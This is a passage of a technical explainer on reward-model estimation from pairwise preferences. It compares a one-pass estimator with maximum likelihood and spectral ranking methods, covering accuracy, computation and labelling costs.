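Li and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones in three settings. In the table, c_V is the coverage term of the best policy, computed from the sum of zzᵀ over all T comparisons, and c_H is the same term computed from H instead. The bounds omit constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Estimator | Bound on lost reward | Time at comparison t | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
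| Fixed stream of pairs | MLE (Zhu and colleagues) | κ√d × c_V | log T on average | t |
| Fixed stream of pairs | One-pass | √d × c_H | constant | constant |
| Team chooses pairs to label | MLE (Das and colleagues) | d√(κ/T) | t log t | t |
| Team chooses pairs to label | One-pass | d√(κ/T) | constant | constant |
| Total over T rounds of use | MLE, in earlier work | dκ√T | t log t | t |
| Total over T rounds of use | One-pass | d√(κT) | constant | constant |

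With a fixed stream of pairs, the MLE is fitted only once, at the end, so the one-pass method reduces computation by only a factor of log T. The reduction is much larger in the other two settings, where the algorithm needs a current estimate to choose each pair.

"Constant" here means that the amount of computation does not grow with t, though it does depend on the number of features, d. Computing a gradient takes on the order of d operations, but inverting H̃ from scratch takes about d³, or 69 billion for 4,096 features. Because each comparison adds a rank-one matrix to H̃, the algorithm can update the inverse directly in about d² operations, or 17 million.

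Counting gradient evaluations therefore understates the one-pass method's computation. For 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, its matrix updates take about 1.7 trillion multiplications. A single MLE fit takes about 5 billion, roughly 360 times fewer, if the loss is well conditioned. Refitting from scratch after every comparison takes about 130 times as many as the one-pass method. The one-pass method with a full matrix saves computation only compared with refitting very often.

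The memory saving also depends on n. Computing the MLE requires storing 410 million numbers for these 100,000 feature differences, while H contains 17 million. With fewer than 4,096 comparisons, H takes more space than the data.

For language models, Li and colleagues avoid building H by combining Hessian-vector products with the conjugate gradient method. Multiplying one comparison's curvature by a vector u gives σ′(θ·z)(z·u)z, which requires only about d operations and no d × d matrix. Conjugate gradient uses only these products to solve H̃v = g for v. Li and colleagues also add damping, a multiple of the identity matrix, to keep the equation stable. These steps reduce the computation to order d.

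This shortcut changes the estimator. An exact product with H requires either the full matrix or another pass over all the old comparisons. An algorithm that stores neither the matrix nor the comparisons can only approximate the accumulated curvature, but the error bound assumes the exact curvature.

### Is the one-pass estimator more accurate?

Li and colleagues describe their method as more efficient both statistically and computationally. Their evidence for the statistical claim is that the method's bounds improve on the MLE's by a factor of √κ in two of the three settings. That improvement is in the proven bounds, not in the estimators themselves.

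Large-sample theory allows a direct comparison of the estimators. Take one parameter with information I per comparison, and suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds. After t comparisons H is close to tI, so the update is approximately

new error = (1 − η/t) × old error + noise with variance η²/(t²I).

The variance of the error then settles at c/t for some constant c. Substituting this form into the update gives

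c = η²/(2η − 1) × 1/I.

The MLE's variance is 1/(tI). The one-pass estimator matches it when η = 1 and has a larger variance for every other η above 1/2.

The first version of the paper sets η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 in its error bound, where B limits the length of θ and L limits the length of the features. When B = L = 1, η is 2.35 and the estimator covered by the theorem has 49% higher variance than the MLE, so it would need about 50% more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. When BL = 5, its variance is 3.4 times the MLE's, and it would need over three times as many comparisons.

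The same theorem sets λ = 84√2 × η(dL² + BL³), which is about 1.1 million for 4,000 features and B = L = 1. At that value, one comparison moves the estimate by at most 0.000004, so 100,000 comparisons that all moved it in the same direction would move it by at most 0.42, although the true θ can have length 1. These settings are convenient for the proof, but anyone using the method would choose a smaller λ and probably a smaller η, which the published guarantee doesn't cover.

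Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that plain stochastic gradient descent can reach the same limiting variance as the MLE while using each comparison only once. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough, and the analyst must average the estimates along the way. Each update takes only about d operations and needs no curvature matrix, but convergence can be slow in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

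### Experiments with language models

Li and colleagues tested both methods on the frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct features described earlier, with comparisons from UltraFeedback. In the first experiment, they gave both methods 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons. The one-pass method reached a lower loss sooner and had higher test accuracy, especially with fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

The MLE baseline in that experiment used stochastic gradient descent, which does not find the exact minimum of the loss in a short run. The result therefore shows that an optimiser with curvature information learns faster than one without it when both use a learning rate of 0.001. It does not show whether the exact MLE would have been less accurate.

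In the second experiment, each method could use 6,400 labels, in batches of eight. The table lists the accuracies reported earlier alongside training times on four Nvidia A800 GPUs.

| Choice of pairs | Estimator | Accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | MLE | 69.5% | 4,876 |
| Random | One-pass | 69.0% | 1,456 |
| Most uncertain | MLE | 69.8% | 4,982 |
| Most uncertain | One-pass | 70.4% | 1,489 |

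The one-pass method took less than a third of the time. The MLE was more accurate by 0.5 percentage points with random pairs, and also more accurate with features from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (67.4% against 66.8%). With uncertain pairs on Llama, the one-pass method was more accurate by 0.6 points. These differences are about as large as the spread over five runs, so neither method was clearly more accurate.

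Li and colleagues attribute the faster training to not reprocessing earlier comparisons. But 6,400 labels in batches of eight make 800 updates, and a baseline that made even one pass over all the data so far at each update would process each comparison 400 times on average. The baseline took only 3.3 times as long as their method. Either it did much less than a full refit at each update, or both methods spent most of their time on the same work, such as running the language model to compute features.

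In a simulation of training during deployment that updated every weight of a smaller reward model, Llama-3.2-1B, the one-pass method performed about as well as maximum likelihood. The method's theory assumes fixed features, so this is evidence, though at a small scale, that it still works when the features change.

### Scores for a fixed list of items

Simpler algorithms are available when each item has its own score, as on a leaderboard of language models. They work with the strengths p = e^r and need only the number of times each item beat every other item.

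Minorisation–maximisation replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that never exceeds it and equals it at the current strengths. Maximising the simpler function therefore can't lower the likelihood. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win for A over B contributes log p_A − log(p_A + p_B). The second term ties the two strengths together, and replacing its logarithm with a tangent line separates them. Each item then has its own one-variable problem, with the solution

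new strength = old strength × (actual wins / expected wins).

Zermelo already used this update to rate chess players. Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 73 of 100, and A beats C in 88 of 100. With all strengths starting at 1, the model predicts 100 wins for each item, but A has 161, B has 100 and C has 39. The first update therefore changes the strengths to 1.61, 1 and 0.39. The ratio of A's strength to B's rises from 1 to 1.61, 2.01 and 2.28 over the first three updates, and eventually converges to 2.70.

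The speed of convergence depends on the comparison graph. For equally good items, each update near the solution replaces an item's error with the average of that error and its opponents' mean error. With 50 items, reducing the error tenfold takes three or four updates if people compare every pair equally often, but about 2,200 if they compare the items only along a chain, because errors then spread only from neighbour to neighbour. The chain also gave the least precise estimates for a given number of comparisons, so a poor design requires more labels and more computing time.

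Rank Centrality, one of the spectral methods that Fang and colleagues survey, computes scores from a random walk. Each step selects one of the current item's opponents at random and moves to it with probability equal to the fraction of their comparisons that the opponent won. Otherwise the walk stays where it is. For the three items above, the walk in the long run spends about 66% of its time at A, 25% at B and 9% at C. These shares are the estimated strengths, and the differences between their logarithms give reward gaps of about 1 between neighbouring items.

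If the win shares follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a walk that visits each item in proportion to its strength moves from A to B as often as from B to A. The long-run share of visits to each item is therefore proportional to its strength, and finding these shares requires only standard linear algebra.

When items have different numbers of opponents, the walk's move probabilities must be put on a common scale to stay comparable, which can make the walk very slow. In a star of 50 equal items, the central item has 49 opponents, so a walk at an outer item stays there on 99% of steps. Accelerated Spectral Ranking uses a faster walk and recovers the same estimate by a linear transformation of the long-run share of time it spends at each item.

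Luce Spectral Ranking extends the idea to data where people choose the best of several items. As Fang and colleagues explain, the method treats the equations that define the MLE as the balance equations of a continuous-time random walk. A single round gives a quick estimate, which for pairwise data matches Rank Centrality's. An iterative version recomputes the transition rates from the latest strength estimates and converges to the MLE.

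### Where spectral methods lose accuracy

The difference between Rank Centrality and the MLE comes down to a weight. At the MLE, each item's actual wins minus its expected wins add up to zero over its opponents. Rank Centrality solves almost the same equation. For item i it is

Σ (p_i + p_j) × (i's actual share of wins against j − the predicted share) = 0,

where the sum runs over i's opponents j, for equal numbers of comparisons per pair. Comparisons that involve a strong item therefore count for more. Since the predicted shares are correct on average, the estimate still converges to the truth. However, the MLE's equal weights give the lowest variance, so unequal ones waste information.

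Suppose three items have rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and people compare each pair equally often. Rank Centrality's estimate of the gap between the two best items has a variance only 3% higher than the MLE's. For the gap between the best and the worst, the variance is 50% higher, and for the gap between the two worst, it is 2.2 times as high. The method gives too much weight to the lopsided results against the best item, which provide little information about how the two weaker ones compare. If all the items are equally good, the weights are equal and Rank Centrality is as efficient as the MLE.

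*Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2022) proves that this inefficiency also affects picking the k best items. The MLE's error rate is as low as any method can achieve, while Rank Centrality's generally is not. The loss is in the constant factor, so Rank Centrality needs a fixed multiple of the comparisons the MLE needs, regardless of dataset size. Fang and colleagues report that both methods can estimate all the scores accurately at once in large random comparison graphs.

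A second step removes the loss of efficiency. The analyst first runs the spectral method to get rough strengths, then divides each pair's transition rates by the sum of its two estimated strengths and solves for the long-run shares again. This cancels the unwanted weight. Errors in the rough strengths have little effect because they only change the weights on quantities whose average is zero. Fang and colleagues credit Fan and colleagues (2025) with proving that a two-step spectral estimator with suitable weights is asymptotically as efficient as the MLE. Under regularity conditions, the result covers general comparison graphs and comparisons of several items.

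For leaderboards, speed is rarely a reason to choose the spectral method. Chatbot Arena's 136,000 comparisons of 53 models reduce to win counts for at most 1,378 pairs, and any of these algorithms can process those counts almost instantly. Speed matters more when there are hundreds of thousands of items. None of these methods applies directly to a reward model that has to score new text.

### What reward-model training costs in practice

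Developers who train a reward model for one epoch use each comparison once, so 100,000 comparisons take 100,000 gradient evaluations, the same number as the one-pass estimator. They don't solve for the exact MLE, and with a fine-tuned network a finite MLE often doesn't exist. Exact refitting therefore mainly adds computation to theoretical online algorithms such as APO, which refits the MLE in every round.

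Computation is usually a small part of the total cost, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a team fine-tunes a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons, each with two responses of 500 tokens including the prompt. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸ in all. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, training costs about $10. If a human label costs $1, the labels cost $100,000.

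| Training schedule | GPU-hours | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch at the end | 3.3 | $10 |
| Retrain from scratch after every 5,000 comparisons | 35 | $105 |
| One epoch over all the data after every comparison | 167,000 | $500,000 |

Under the first two schedules, computation accounts for at most about 0.1% of the total cost. It costs more than the labels only if the team retrains the whole network after every comparison, which no practical system needs to do. These prices are assumptions, but the conclusion would hold for the first schedule even if labels cost ten cents each and computation cost ten times as much.

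With a frozen network, refitting takes even less computation. The team runs the language model once per response and stores the feature differences. For 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, the differences take up about 1.6 gigabytes, and running the network takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the loss is well conditioned, refitting the reward head from scratch after every comparison would add about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than a thousandth as much. This requires on the order of n² log n gradient evaluations, but each takes very little computation once the features are in memory.

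When people provide the labels, statistical efficiency is therefore worth far more than computing time. A method that needs 1% more comparisons costs this team an extra $1,000, a hundred times the price of training the model. If the one-pass estimator's variance really were 49% higher than the MLE's, it would need about 49,000 more labels to match the MLE.

When another model supplies the labels, frequent retraining could easily become the largest expense. A judge model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to process one of these comparisons, roughly three times as many as training the reward model on it. Labelling all 100,000 comparisons costs about $30.

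The choice of estimator can also depend on whether past comparisons can be stored. Li and colleagues note that keeping and reprocessing every comparison is impractical on small devices with little storage. A service that collects preferences from its users may also be unable to keep their conversations for privacy reasons. Without the earlier data, the MLE cannot be refitted, so a one-pass estimator is useful even if it is somewhat less accurate.
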